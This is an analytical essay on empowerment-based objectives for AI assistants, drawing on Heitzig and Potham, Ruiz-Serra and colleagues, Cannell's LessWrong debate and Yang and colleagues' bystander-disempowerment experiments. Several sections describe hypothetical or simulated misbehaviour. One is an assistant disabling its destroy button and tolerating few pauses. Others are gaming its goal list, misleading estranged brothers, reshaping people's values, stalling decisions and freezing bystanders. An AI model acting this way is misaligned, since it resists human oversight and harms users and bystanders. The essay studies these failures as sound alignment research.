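| Eight rooms, buttons work 50% of the time | 0.60 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Four rooms, every button leads to a random room | 0 bits | 0 bits | −2 bits |

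The unreliable four-room panel scores well above the dependable two-room panel when ζ is 1 and just below it when ζ is 2. The ranking changes at about 1.94, so a small adjustment to ζ near that value can change which panel the assistant would install.

The biggest advantage over effective empowerment is that a person's habits no longer limit the score. Capability is the chance that the person would succeed if they tried, so fixing the stiff door or restoring the swimming pool's ramp raises individual power whatever the person usually does.

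The assistant can calculate individual power without guessing a person's goal, but it needs a model of how people would pursue goals they may never have had. Goal inference relies on the same kind of model, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal both the model and the goals. If the model is wrong, the scores will still be wrong.

### What the axioms demand

Heitzig and Potham derive most of the formula from axioms, conditions they think any reasonable measure should meet. For instance, capability must be zero only for goals the person has no chance of attaining, and it must rise when better next states become more likely. Many formulas meet these conditions, so they choose the simplest, a discounted average, and describe this as a pragmatic choice.

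*Coverage* requires every state to belong to at least one goal on the list, so a person has always attained at least one. The sum is therefore at least 1, and power is never negative. If the hall counts as a goal, the four dependable buttons give log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, and the four random ones give 0.32 bits instead of −2.

*Neutrality* requires that power depend only on how many goals the person can attain at each level of capability, not on which goals they are. If an assistant makes it easier for someone to see their grandchildren and harder to change the colour of their bathroom, so that the two goals swap levels of capability, the person's power stays the same.

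*Reliability preference* requires that moving some capability from a harder goal to an easier one increases power, so ζ must be more than 1. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, an earlier version of the work, Heitzig and Potham (2025) compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The two would tie if ζ were 1, because two goals at 100% and four goals at 50% both add up to 2. With ζ at 2, the coin tosses add up to only 1, so the choice between certain outcomes gives more power.

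The other axioms determine the rest of the formula. Goals that the person cannot attain add nothing, so a designer cannot inflate the measure by listing impossible ones. A delay that shrinks every capability by the same factor must not change the ranking of situations, which requires an exponent such as ζ. A person's power across two independent games must be the sum of their power in each, which requires the logarithm.

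The axioms do not fix ζ, and Heitzig and Potham argue for 2 from symmetry. A person who fully controls which of four rooms they reach has 2 bits of power. If chance decides instead, Heitzig and Potham think the score should be equally far below zero, and ζ = 2 gives exactly −2. But their coverage condition rules out negative power, so the argument relies on a case that breaks that condition. They also point out that the related formulas are simpler when ζ is 2, which is a reasonable ground for a default but little evidence of how much anybody minds risk.

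### People who make mistakes

Empowerment describes the best possible use of a person's options. Individual power can instead describe somebody who sometimes picks the wrong one. Heitzig and Potham work this out for a person who chooses from a menu of k options, each of which fulfils a different goal. A parameter β sets how reliable the person is, and they pick the option they want with probability

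e^β ÷ (e^β + k − 1)

With β at 2, the person picks correctly 88% of the time from two options, 60% from six and 13% from fifty. With ζ at 2, their individual power for those menus is 0.63, 1.09 and −0.22 bits. Individual power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or 6.4 here, so an assistant that maximised it would offer six. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer all fifty, which gives 5.64 bits of empowerment.

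The shorter menu can make people less likely to get what they want. Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of fifty things. From the full menu, they pick the right one 13% of the time. If the assistant offers six without knowing the goal, the wanted item is among them 12% of the time, and the person then picks it 60% of the time, so they succeed only 7% of the time. The short menu comes from combining human error with the preference for reliable attainment. Error alone would not produce it, because the best menu grows without limit as ζ approaches 1. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this effect. Their model also leaves out the time and effort of reading fifty options, which would be a better reason to cut the list.

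The best menu also depends heavily on how capable the assistant thinks the person is. It has two options at β = 1 and nineteen at β = 3. An assistant that underestimates someone would therefore show them far fewer of their options, and they might never find out what was missing.

An assistant that models people's beliefs has a reason to make commitments. Suppose it controls two reliable but unlabelled buttons, one for the kitchen and one for the garden. The person has to guess which is which, so each goal has a capability of 50% and individual power is −1 bit. If the assistant labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, power rises to 1 bit. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the buttons do different things whether or not they are labelled.

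Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this for a perfectly rational person who thinks the assistant might do anything it has not ruled out. If the person's goals do not depend on whether the assistant commits, the assistant never loses by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, and it usually gains. They had obtained a similar result in 2025 by modelling the person as a pessimist who expects the worst action still open to the assistant. They said they chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic.

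An assistant with only a few buttons has to decide what each should do. Heitzig and Potham suggest sorting the possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons and giving each button the behaviour that serves its group best. The results would depend on which goals are listed, so a list mostly about travel would probably lead to mostly travel buttons.

In a small experiment in the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham put a simulated person behind a locked door in a grid with a robot. The robot did not know which cell the person wanted to reach and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour without guessing the person's goal. But the empowerment assistants also did well in a grid where every goal is a place.

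### What attainment guarantees

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare individual power with empowerment by means of a third quantity, *goal revelation*. This is the information, in bits, that an observer who watches what happens gains about which goal the person was pursuing. They prove that

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information in the person's actions ≤ empowerment

The lower bound comes from a guessing argument. The more reliably people attain the goals they pursue, the more accurately an observer can guess those goals from what they attained. The middle step holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The last step holds because empowerment is the maximum over all possible behaviour, which includes the person's actual behaviour.

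The proof of the floor requires that all goals are equally likely, that no two can both count as attained, and that the person has attained none at the start. This last condition is the opposite of coverage. In the hall with four buttons that work 70% of the time, if the person wants each room equally often, the three upper quantities are all 0.64 bits. The floor is also 0.64 bits when ζ is 1, but only 0.19 bits when ζ is 2.

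Raising individual power therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for everything else in the chain, but high values of the other quantities do not guarantee high individual power. Empowerment can be high while nobody attains anything, as in the switch board example, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same is true of goal revelation. In their example, a person has two possible goals, and the interface delivers the chosen one 90% of the time and otherwise fails. Somebody then rewires the interface so that each choice produces the other goal. The person keeps making the same choices and now never gets what they want. An observer who knows the wiring can still work out the goal whenever the interface does not fail, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits both before and after the rewiring.

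Measures of the information between actions and outcomes have the same limitation. Swapping the results of two actions does not change how well actions predict outcomes, so an assistant trained on effective empowerment would treat the two interfaces the same. But with ζ at 2, individual power is 0.70 bits for the working interface and minus infinity for the rewired one. A real person would probably notice the swap and start choosing the opposite option. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that the person doesn't adapt, so the result matters most for interfaces too complicated for people to work out, or for mistakes that people make only once.

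Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments of 50 states each. In every state the person had eight actions, each of which could lead to five outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome was a possible goal. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, while goal revelation and the floor had the same best state in 41.8%.

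The disagreement is smaller than the researchers' comparison to a coin flip suggests, because with 50 states to choose from, random picks would match only 2% of the time. The state with the highest floor averaged the 96th percentile for revelation, so an assistant that used the wrong measure would usually have lost little. But these environments contained no useless switches or rewired interfaces, and agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation also used ζ = 1, which the reliability axiom excludes. The researchers give no best-state figure for empowerment against individual power, the comparison a designer would most want. The rank correlation for that pair was 0.58, the lowest of the three.

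A second lower bound may be more useful in practice, because a company could calculate it from records of real use. It depends on how often people attain the goal they are pursuing and how many of the possible goals an average interaction satisfies. With eight possible goals, a 90% success rate and two goals satisfied per interaction, revelation is at least 1.37 bits. But the bound would still be 0.42 bits if people never attained the goal they were pursuing and every interaction satisfied two others, so anyone who uses it to monitor a system also has to check whether people succeed more often than chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this bound, since that would corrupt the measurement.

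### Even odds under another name

Individual power contains no belief about which goal a person has. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the formula can be rewritten as

I(s) = log₂ N + log₂ (chance of success when all N goals are equally likely)

Here the chance of success for each goal is its capability raised to the power ζ. An assistant with no belief about the person's goal therefore ranks situations the same way as one that believes every goal on the list is equally likely. This assumption of equally likely goals is part of the objective in individual power, whereas *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* needed it only for its theorem.

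In the hall with two doors, A and B therefore get the same scores as when the assistant counted rooms, so the assistant will open A even if everyone in the building wants room 4.

Heitzig and Potham's measure draws on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do. Some versions of that approach need a list of fundamental capabilities, which Heitzig and Potham point out is difficult to compile. Giving some goals more weight would also impose the designer's view of what matters. These are fair reasons to start with equal weights, but they don't show that equal weights favour nobody.

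The reliability axiom also gives more weight to improving the chances of goals that are already likely to be attained. Suppose an assistant can use an hour to raise the chance of attaining one goal by ten percentage points. With ζ = 2, going from 80 to 90% adds 0.17 to the sum, while going from 10 to 20% adds 0.03. If a woman recovering from a stroke has a 10% chance of walking again and an 80% chance of being able to use her new television, the assistant will spend the hour on the television, even if she cares only about walking. No published criticism makes this point, but it follows from the axiom. The axiom is easier to accept for the choice between certain outcomes and coin tosses, where nothing suggests that the person cares more about one goal than another.

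Goals of keeping something as it is, such as staying faithful to something, also count for less than goals of getting somewhere, unless the discount is very slight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend capability to goals such as never entering a room, which a person has certainly attained only when the whole period is over. With γ at 0.9 and a period of ten steps, a person certain to keep out of the room has a capability of 0.35, compared with 0.9 for a person certain to reach a room in one step. After squaring, these goals contribute 0.12 and 0.81.

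### Who writes the list

Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from large language models, which are trained on a great deal of what people write about their wishes. This would require statistics about people in general but no data about the particular person. They expect this approach to reduce the harm from wrong models of individuals' goals. But the list would have the most entries for wishes that people often write down and describe in many ways, which may not be the wishes that matter most to them.

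The problem is bigger if the assistant can influence the list of goals. In the hall with four unreliable buttons, individual power is 0.97 bits, and repairing all four buttons would raise it to 2. Adding ten trivial goals that the person is certain to attain, such as having the hall lamp on the left or right of the table, would raise it to 3.58 bits and leave the buttons unreliable. The axiom about unattainable goals does not prevent this, because these goals are attainable. An assistant that learned its list of goals from experience could arrive at such a list without intending to cheat, because its score improved when it distinguished more situations that people could easily bring about.

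Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, state that a robot which maximises individual power can game the choice of its goal family. They say they study this failure, and a design change to fix it, in a companion manuscript. That manuscript does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so readers cannot yet judge the fix.

Making every state a goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, would leave no separate list to game. In a world that branches like a tree, where no two paths lead to the same state, the formula then becomes

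2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ P(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′) is the chance that a person who tries to reach s′ next will succeed. The calculation is faster because the program no longer goes through the goals one by one. But if the person always succeeds and delay doesn't matter, every P is 1 and γ is effectively 1. The formula then adds 1 for the present state and 1 for every state that can follow, so it counts reachable states.

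Heitzig and Potham suggest using the same formula when the world isn't a tree, with each possible path counting as a goal. For the board of seven switches with three steps, this gives 585 paths, or 9.19 bits. The four rooms give 16, or 4 bits, if entering a room ends the episode. An assistant using this version would choose the switches and block the rooms, as an assistant that maximised empowerment would. This calculation is unpublished, but anyone can repeat it from the formula. It suggests that individual power solves the problem of useless futures only when somebody supplies a list of goals that leaves them out.

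### Learning which goals are likely

At the end of their paper, Heitzig and Potham propose a middle ground between individual power and the assistance game. The assistant would start out ignorant of people's goals and then learn from their behaviour how likely each goal is. In the formula, an average weighted by these probabilities would replace the plain sum:

I(s) = log₂ Σ p(g) · C(s, g)^ζ

When all goals are equally probable, this ranks situations as before, but changing the probabilities can change the ranking. In the hall with two doors, the assistant opens B once the probability that the person wants room 4 is above one half. Weighting goals by probability answers the objection about the building where everybody wants room 4, and it lets the woman recovering from a stroke make walking count for more.

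A little evidence can change the assistant's choice. Suppose it starts with a 25% probability that a woman wants each room, and assumes that a person heads towards room 4 70% of the time if they want it and 10% of the time if they want another room. After seeing her head that way once, the assistant raises the probability for room 4 to 70% and opens B. If she only went over to switch on the light, it has shut her out of the other three rooms because of a wrong guess, which is the mistake that empowerment was meant to prevent.

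Heitzig and Potham would control this with two rates, one for learning and one for unlearning. An assistant that never learns only empowers, while one that learns quickly and never unlearns becomes an ordinary goal-inferring assistant. With rates in between, the assistant gradually forgets what it has inferred. If the probability moves halfway back to 25% every night, the 70% falls to 47.5% by morning, and the assistant opens A again.

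The best rate of unlearning depends on how steady a person's wishes are, which is hard to judge from a record of choices, as in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. A slow rate suits someone who has wanted room 4 for thirty years, and a fast one suits someone still trying out the rooms. The assistant or its designer would have to find out which kind of person they are dealing with before choosing a rate.

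## How far ahead the objective looks, and why unspent resources score well

A woman who has wanted room 4 for thirty years may want to move in and hand back the keys to the other rooms. Her score would then fall on both empowerment and individual power, because she could reach four rooms before and can reach only one afterwards. The same problem arises more often with money, since spending savings on one thing gives up the others they could have bought. How much the score falls, and whether anything makes up for it, depends on the horizon, which is how far ahead the objective looks.

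### Sixteen things to buy

Suppose a woman's savings will pay for any one of 16 things, none of which she can return, and that buying takes one step. In the formula for individual power, with ζ at 2 and γ at 0.9, each purchase has a capability of 0.9 and adds 0.81 to the sum. Still having the savings counts as a goal she has already attained and adds 1. Her score is

log₂(1 + 16 × 0.81) = log₂ 13.96 ≈ 3.8 bits

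After she buys a piano, she has attained one goal and cannot attain the others, so the sum is 1 and the score is 0 bits. The score is the same whether she had saved for a piano all her life or bought it by mistake. Changing the discount rate changes the size of the drop but not its direction. With γ at 0.99 her score falls from 4.06 bits to 0, and with γ at 0.5 it falls from 2.32 bits to 0.

The example exaggerates the drop because it stops at the purchase. A piano lets its owner learn many pieces, and a more detailed model would include them. The horizon determines how much these later options count. Suppose today is the last day the woman could spend her savings on a course instead, and the course leads to any one of 40 jobs three steps later.

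| Discount rate γ | She keeps the savings | She takes the course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.80 bits | 4.48 bits |
| 0.7 | 3.14 bits | 2.51 bits |

An assistant that looks further ahead favours the course, so a long horizon can favour spending money, but it also favours waiting. If the course takes new students at every step, the savings can still pay for it later, and at 0.9 keeping them scores 5.0 bits against 4.48 for enrolling. Before enrolling, she can still reach everything she could reach afterwards. If nothing is left to chance and delay carries no penalty, an irreversible step can therefore never raise the score. The assistant has a reason to favour such a step only if it is impatient or there is a deadline.

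### Why the assistant does not simply block the sale

An assistant that maximised the woman's score would not gain by blocking all her purchases, because her capabilities depend on how the assistant will behave. If it blocked every purchase, she could attain none of the 16 goals, so each capability would be zero and her score would be 0 bits instead of 3.8, even with the money still in the bank.

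This counterweight does more to protect her ability to buy something than to protect the purchase itself. Her capabilities do not depend on whether she ever tries to buy anything, so an assistant that talked her out of buying would keep her at 3.8 bits indefinitely. Heitzig and Potham have the assistant predict behaviour by averaging over all possible goals, so it would have a reason to persuade her only if its model of people accounted for what they have heard.

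Heitzig and Potham use a second discount rate for the assistant, which sets how much it cares about people's later power compared with their power now. Suppose the assistant must fix in advance the month in which the woman may spend her savings, and that she will buy one of the 16 things as soon as she can. A later date lowers her score at the start, because every purchase is further off, but it also delays the months at 0 bits that follow the purchase. With γ at 0.9 a month for her, the paper's remaining parameters at 1 and a long life after the purchase, the best date for an assistant that cares only about the present is one month away. If the assistant's own monthly discount rate is 0.5, the best date is five months away, and at 0.9 it is twelve, so a more patient assistant makes her wait longer for something she could have had in a month. Heitzig and Potham don't give this example, but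 it follows from their formula.

### The argument that long-term goals converge

The case for looking far ahead is that people with different aims need much the same things for a long time before their plans diverge. Jacob Cannell made this argument in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with health, wealth, knowledge and allies, and the longer the plan, the more of it consists of acquiring them. Cannell concludes that an AI far more capable than people would not need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us".

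In the comments he put the claim as a limit. Let V be the value of the world to a person at each moment, P the person's power, and β a discount rate:

as β → 1, the best plan for Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ the best plan for Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t. He expects this to hold for a wide class of values, but concedes that it fails for someone who wants to die. He adds that values drift, so errors in modelling what someone will want in the distant future compound. An AI that properly accounted for this would be almost completely uncertain about those wants, and he thinks maximising empowerment is equivalent to serving such a spread of possible values. This supports the assumption that goals are equally likely without relying on how common each goal is today. It applies only to the far future, because what people will want next week is much less uncertain.

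Cannell refers to convergence theorems but does not prove the limit. Turner and colleagues prove a weaker result, which counts the reward functions for which it is best to keep options open. An example in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* shows the difference. A student can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to a trade school, which leads to a third and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives the student more power, but if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is the better plan two times in three. The detour matters less as β approaches 1, because later rewards are then discounted less, so the example is compatible with Cannell's limit. But that limit does not describe real people, for whom a few years at the wrong school are a significant loss.

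Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which is about whether moral views will converge, notes that people who disagree about what makes a life good still agree that health is usually good for a person. It predicts that this agreement will probably break down once people have as much health and wealth as they can use and turn to what they value for its own sake. On that view, Cannell's argument covers the period when people are still acquiring useful things.

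### What the options are for

Several readers objected that an AI which cared only about people's power would never let them stop gathering it and use it. Charlie Steiner, in a comment on Cannell's post, argued that an AI that only wanted him to be powerful would oppose his using the power, since he might lose it that way. It would do best to persuade him to want power for its own sake, or to rewrite his values so that he did, and it would do the same to a sadist. Steiner compared a person's changing values to water running downhill, and objected that too many different starting points would lead to the same end.

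Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developed the objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). He separates things people want for their own sake, such as beauty, friendship, love and fun, from the power they pursue to get them. An AI that maximised people's power would not want them to "cash in" that power, and would have a reason to make them stop wanting to. Byrnes notes that this sounds contradictory, since the AI wants people to have power but prevents them from using it. He explains that people with power now can choose to have less later, so an AI that always wants them to be powerful later can never let them be powerful now.

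Cannell believes that drives for status, curiosity and fun mostly approximate empowerment, so an AI that pursued empowerment would preserve them. Byrnes replied that people want fun for its own sake, whatever evolutionary process produced the desire. He also expects a powerful optimiser to find the places where an approximation fails. Friendship, for example, helps people cooperate. If automatic contracts did that better, the AI might replace feelings of trust with contracts, and by its own measure people would be better off.

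Cannell concedes part of this in his list of anticipated questions, where he writes that optimising only for empowerment "may eventually change us or strip away some of our human values", though not most of them. He expects the change to be limited for two reasons. The AI would have to leave people recognisably themselves, or it would be empowering somebody else. It would also usually be easier for a very capable AI to make a person rich directly than to make them greedy. The second reason covers acquiring wealth, but Steiner and Byrnes were more worried about spending it, and changing what someone wants may still be the most efficient way to stop them spending a fortune.

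### Cannell's two repairs

Cannell accepts that an AI optimising purely for long-term empowerment would always favour saving. He proposes matching the AI's discount rate to the person's, so that it gives up some later options for present ones. He also proposes learning people's short-term values directly and using empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title includes the word "almost".

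In reply to Byrnes, Cannell suggested an AI that maximises people's empowerment as of 2048, so that how they used it in 2049 would not affect the AI's objective. Byrnes agreed that this avoids his specific problem. Cannell wants to replace the fixed date with a gradual schedule. Stephen Zhao, who had considered researching human empowerment, doubted that anyone could easily choose the cut-off, because too short a horizon would make the AI short-sighted, while too long a horizon would stop it from ever letting people spend their money.

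In the example of the 16 purchases, a matched discount rate shortens the wait but never gives the purchase a positive value, because at every rate the woman's score is higher before she buys than after. A model of what she wants would have to supply the reason to buy, so most of the fix comes from the second repair, which is goal inference. Cannell thinks short-term wants are much easier to model than long-term ones. That seems plausible for meals, but it is less reassuring for cases like the bank customer imagined by Sikes and Sreedharan, whose chatbot misunderstood a wish about this month's rent.

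Cannell also argues that much apparent spending converts one form of empowerment into another. Money spent on an evening with friends buys social influence, and a tourist who pays for a submarine trip, one of Zhao's examples, gets knowledge and a good story. He allows that an expensive meal eaten alone at home is a real loss of empowerment for a short-term pleasure. But many decisions that close off options are neither conversions nor short-term pleasures. Someone who gives away a fortune, takes a monastic vow or ties themselves to a tree to stop a road being built, another of Zhao's examples, may be acting on their longest-held value. Dividing values into short-term pleasures and long-term options leaves out values like these.

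### The case of suicide

The commenter JenniferRM asked what such an AI would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, she decided that she had had enough and wanted to die. Cannell answered that an AI optimising solely for her empowerment would never want her to give up, though by then she might be powerful enough to ignore it. JenniferRM replied that if she had to overpower or negotiate with the AI, the design would have failed. She added that the same problem would arise for anyone who wanted slightly less than the maximum power.

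Zhao thought the example showed that empowerment is not safe to maximise. Cannell counted it in favour of empowerment, because he thought any well-designed AI would prevent suicide. He imagines a contented man, Bob, who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray damages his brain. Before the injury, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure. This is a good argument for intervening in Bob's case, and many people in a suicidal crisis are in a similar position. But it does not settle JenniferRM's case, in which there is no injury to reverse and the decision follows centuries of reflection. Zhao pointed out that several countries permit euthanasia. An objective that rules it out therefore favours one side of a moral dispute, even though no one wrote that preference into the formula.

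### Orders that cannot be undone

Heitzig and Potham derive a more cooperative assistant than the one Cannell's critics feared. In their example, a person wants the assistant to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant commits in advance to a number of confirmations it will require before acting, and starts the exchange again if one fails. Each extra question catches more mistakes, but it also takes a step and gives the person another chance to make one. With γ at 0.99, the discounted chance of getting the right result is 0.891 if the assistant obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks for confirmation once and then obeys. With γ at 0.9, delay lowers this chance more, and the assistant obeys immediately.

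An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to check a request with the person first, because empowerment doesn't account for human mistakes. Individual power is better in this respect, because an assistant that maximised it would guard against a slip and then do what the person asked.

However, the assistant in the example cares only about the person's present power, so it gains nothing by stalling. Heitzig and Potham mention a second motive for asking, which is that delaying an irreversible act leaves the person in charge of the decision for longer. The same motive pushed the woman's purchase from one month to twelve. A patient assistant would have both motives, and the person it kept asking could not easily tell which one was behind the questions.

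Heitzig and Potham also consider whether an assistant would let people switch it off. A working pause button adds a bit to a person's power, because they can then choose whether the assistant runs. But pausing removes the assistant's help for a while, and a button that destroys the assistant removes it permanently. They conclude that for most settings the assistant disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working, unless people would pause it too often or lose too much while it is off. In their simulation, the person has 100 bits of power with the assistant and 90 without. If there is a real chance that someone would destroy it, the assistant allows pausing as long as the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11.

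That limit looks too generous. By the paper's definition, with the parameters for inequality at 1, a state in which the person has y bits should add 2⁻ʸ to the total that the assistant tries to keep low. The proof adds 1/y instead, which greatly understates a loss of 10 bits. With 2⁻ʸ, an assistant worth 10 bits leaves the pause button working only if the chance of a pause is below about 1 in 1,000. For an assistant worth 2 bits, the limit is about 1 in 3. The qualitative conclusion still holds for assistants that help a little. But an assistant would tolerate a pause less the more people depend on it, and pausing matters most for the assistants people depend on.

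Heitzig and Potham expect a similar pattern with means of self-harm, which the assistant would provide only if it believed the person would most probably not use them. They point out that the assistant refuses to be paused or destroyed only when refusing increases people's total power by its measure, so they are not sure the refusal is undesirable. Someone who wanted to get rid of the assistant for reasons other than power would probably be more certain that it is undesirable.

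### Keeping, spending and giving away

So the horizon favours people who hold on to what they have. Suppose two sisters each inherit savings that would buy any one of the 16 things. One buys a boat at 30 and sails it for the rest of her life, while the other keeps her savings until she is 80. In the simple model, the second sister has 3.8 bits of empowerment every year for fifty years and the first has 0, although the first may have had exactly the life she wanted.

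If an assistant could add 16 more possible purchases for one of the sisters, it would choose the first, who has spent her money, even though the second has the higher score. This would raise the first sister's score by 3.8 bits, compared with only 0.95 for the second. The bias is in the kind of help the first sister gets, because the assistant has a reason to replace her savings but none to help her sail.

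An assistant that maximises individual power can also help someone who wants fewer options because she knows her own weaknesses. Suppose that half the time a gambler tries to buy one of the 16 things, she ends up in a casino and loses everything. Her individual power is 2.3 bits, counting the casino as a goal too. If the assistant keeps her out of the casino, it rises to 3.8 bits. Her empowerment would fall slightly, from log₂ 18 to log₂ 17, because she could reach one place fewer. This is an advantage of modelling people's mistakes, but the assistant would have the same reason to shut out a gambler who had never asked for help.

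The objective has the most trouble serving someone who wants fewer options and is not making a mistake. One commenter on Cannell's post noted that people may want to limit their own power because they think power corrupts, or because they want others to have it. If a woman's wish to give her savings away is on the list of goals, it counts as one more goal beside the 16 purchases and raises her score from 3.8 to 3.9 bits. After checking once that she meant it, an assistant like the one in Heitzig and Potham's example would carry out the order, which would reduce her score to 0 bits and give the assistant a reason to find her more money.

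## Ties to other people, and harm to bystanders

When the woman gives her savings away, the recipients have more options. Her score doesn't include their gain, because empowerment and individual power both measure what one person can bring about. Most of what people do involves others more closely than a gift does, and its effect on the score depends on whose actions the formula counts.

Suppose a man without children spends his evenings in eight ways, two at home and six out, all equally often. His effective empowerment for an evening is 3 bits. His neighbour will not leave her small child, so she alternates between the two ways of spending an evening at home and has 1 bit. An assistant could raise her score to 3 bits either by finding six more things that she and the child like doing at home or by getting her out as often as the man. She may well want a babysitter, but the assistant would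 have as much reason to send one after she had refused, or to coax the child into managing without her. This is an inference from the formula, not a published finding.

The original measure would not penalise her, because nothing stops her from walking out of the door, so she already has 3 bits of empowerment. But effective empowerment penalises commitments that show only in behaviour.

### Other people as noise

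Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment for a single agent. To extend it to several, someone has to decide how to count the others' actions. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, count them as noise on the line between an agent's actions and their results. In the simplest case, where each agent controls one quantity and all variation follows a bell curve, their formula becomes

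E = ½ log₂(1 + S ÷ (N + M))

S is the variance in what the agent observes that comes from its own actions, M is the variance that comes from everyone else's actions, and N is the noise in the agent's sensor. If S is 3 and N is 1, an agent on its own has 1 bit of empowerment. If a second agent's actions add a variance of 2, the first agent's empowerment falls to half a bit. With these numbers, a husband who helps decide what's for dinner halves his wife's empowerment over it, even if the two of them cook better together.

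Shah and colleagues then had simulated agents maximise their own empowerment. Two agents joined by a tendon formed a hierarchy when one was stronger, and cooperated when their strengths were similar. A flock of 125 agents split into two groups moving in opposite directions, whereas flocks in the standard model settle on one direction.

An assistant resembles what Shah and colleagues call an altruistic agent, which maximises another agent's empowerment instead of its own. The assistant can raise its user's score by increasing S, making the user's actions more effective. It can also raise the score by reducing M, and the easiest way to do that may be to keep other people from doing anything.

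### Partners who keep their word

Individual power accounts for other people differently. A person's capability for a goal depends partly on the model's predictions of how everyone else will behave, so dependable help raises it. Suppose each of the mother's eight goals for the evening includes somebody looking after the child. With ζ at 2 and no discount for delay, her score depends on whom she can ask.

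| Who could look after the child while she is out | What she can attain | Individual power |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 goals for certain | 1 bit |
| A partner who keeps half his promises | 2 for certain, 6 at 50% | 1.81 bits |
| A partner who keeps nine promises in ten | 2 for certain, 6 at 90% | 2.78 bits |

An assistant that maximised her individual power would therefore value a good partner and have a reason to help him keep his promises. But if the listed goals were simply outcomes such as "at the cinema", regardless of who was minding the child, she would have 3 bits of power even with nobody to help her, and the assistant would have no reason to look for help.

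Shared rules work in a similar way. If two people meet in a narrow corridor and each picks a side at random, they block each other half the time. If everybody keeps left, they always pass. Each has given up a choice, yet "get past" now adds 1 to each person's sum instead of 0.25. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to follow such norms because it would predict that most people follow them and that breaking them causes harm or confusion. They say a simple empowerment-based assistant would ignore norms. The argument covers only norms that help people reach goals. A weekly day of rest when shops close would lower everybody's score, unless the list of goals included things people can do only when their friends are also free.

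The measure also captures norms better than devotion. When it computes one person's capability, it averages everyone else's behaviour over all the goals they might have. Suppose two friends play chess every Thursday, and the model includes eight equally likely things that each might want to do that evening, one of them chess. The modelled chance that the friend turns up is one in eight, although she has come every week for thirty years. After squaring, the game adds 1/64 to the sum instead of 1. Norms don't have this problem because people follow them whatever else they want. The friend's loyalty is a goal of her own, so an assistant that holds no beliefs about people's goals can't rely on it. Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this consequence, but it follows from the first of their axioms for capability. Their suggestion of learning how likely each goal is would reduce the problem, but it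 would require some goal inference.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) discuss a risk to trust. People sometimes do better if they hold false beliefs about one another, and the assistant might encourage such beliefs. For example, two estranged brothers might each be willing to apologise only if he thought the other was about to. The assistant could tell each brother that the other was about to apologise, whether or not it was true. Heitzig and Potham suggested that penalising any gap between what people expect of each other and what they actually do would discourage this.

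### The box in the hallway

*Bystander disempowerment* occurs when an assistant that serves one person reduces someone else's empowerment. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) raised this problem for caregiving robots, which may have the general task of making someone more independent. Earlier work had assumed one person and one assistant, but homes also contain caregivers and relatives.

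Their full paper of November 2025, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, introduced Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds containing boxes, an assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander. Each person earns a reward for reaching a goal cell, and neither reward depends on the other, so both can succeed. The assistant sees everything except the goals. To estimate a person's empowerment, the program tries each possible first move, simulates many futures in which everyone then moves at random, and calculates how much the first move reveals about where the person ends up. The measure therefore covers only freedom of movement.

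In the main example, the user starts in a corner behind boxes, and the bystander is in a hallway. The assistant pushes a box to the right, which frees the user and shuts the bystander in. The user would have been just as well off if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it never did, because its objective didn't reward doing so.

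The researchers revised the paper in 2026 under the title *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and added a theorem about when this happens. Disempowerment emerges when the assistant systematically chooses local trade-offs, which are single steps that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. One such step need not do lasting harm. Suppose that pushing a box gives the user 1 bit of empowerment and takes 1 bit from the bystander, and that moving it again later would restore the bystander's bit without affecting the user. An assistant that took both steps would leave the bystander no worse off. But an assistant that scores only the user's empowerment has no reason to take the second step, so the bystander's losses accumulate.

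The bystander also lost empowerment when the assistant had different abilities. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less, but the bystander lost about as much. The bystander also lost empowerment when the assistant had no body and could move any box on the grid. In a third version, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps at a time. It learned to do so more and more during training, and the more it froze the bystander, the more empowerment the user had. This is the second route in the formula of Shah and colleagues, where an agent's empowerment rises when others do less. The effect was significant for all four goal-agnostic objectives that Yang and colleagues tried in these examples.

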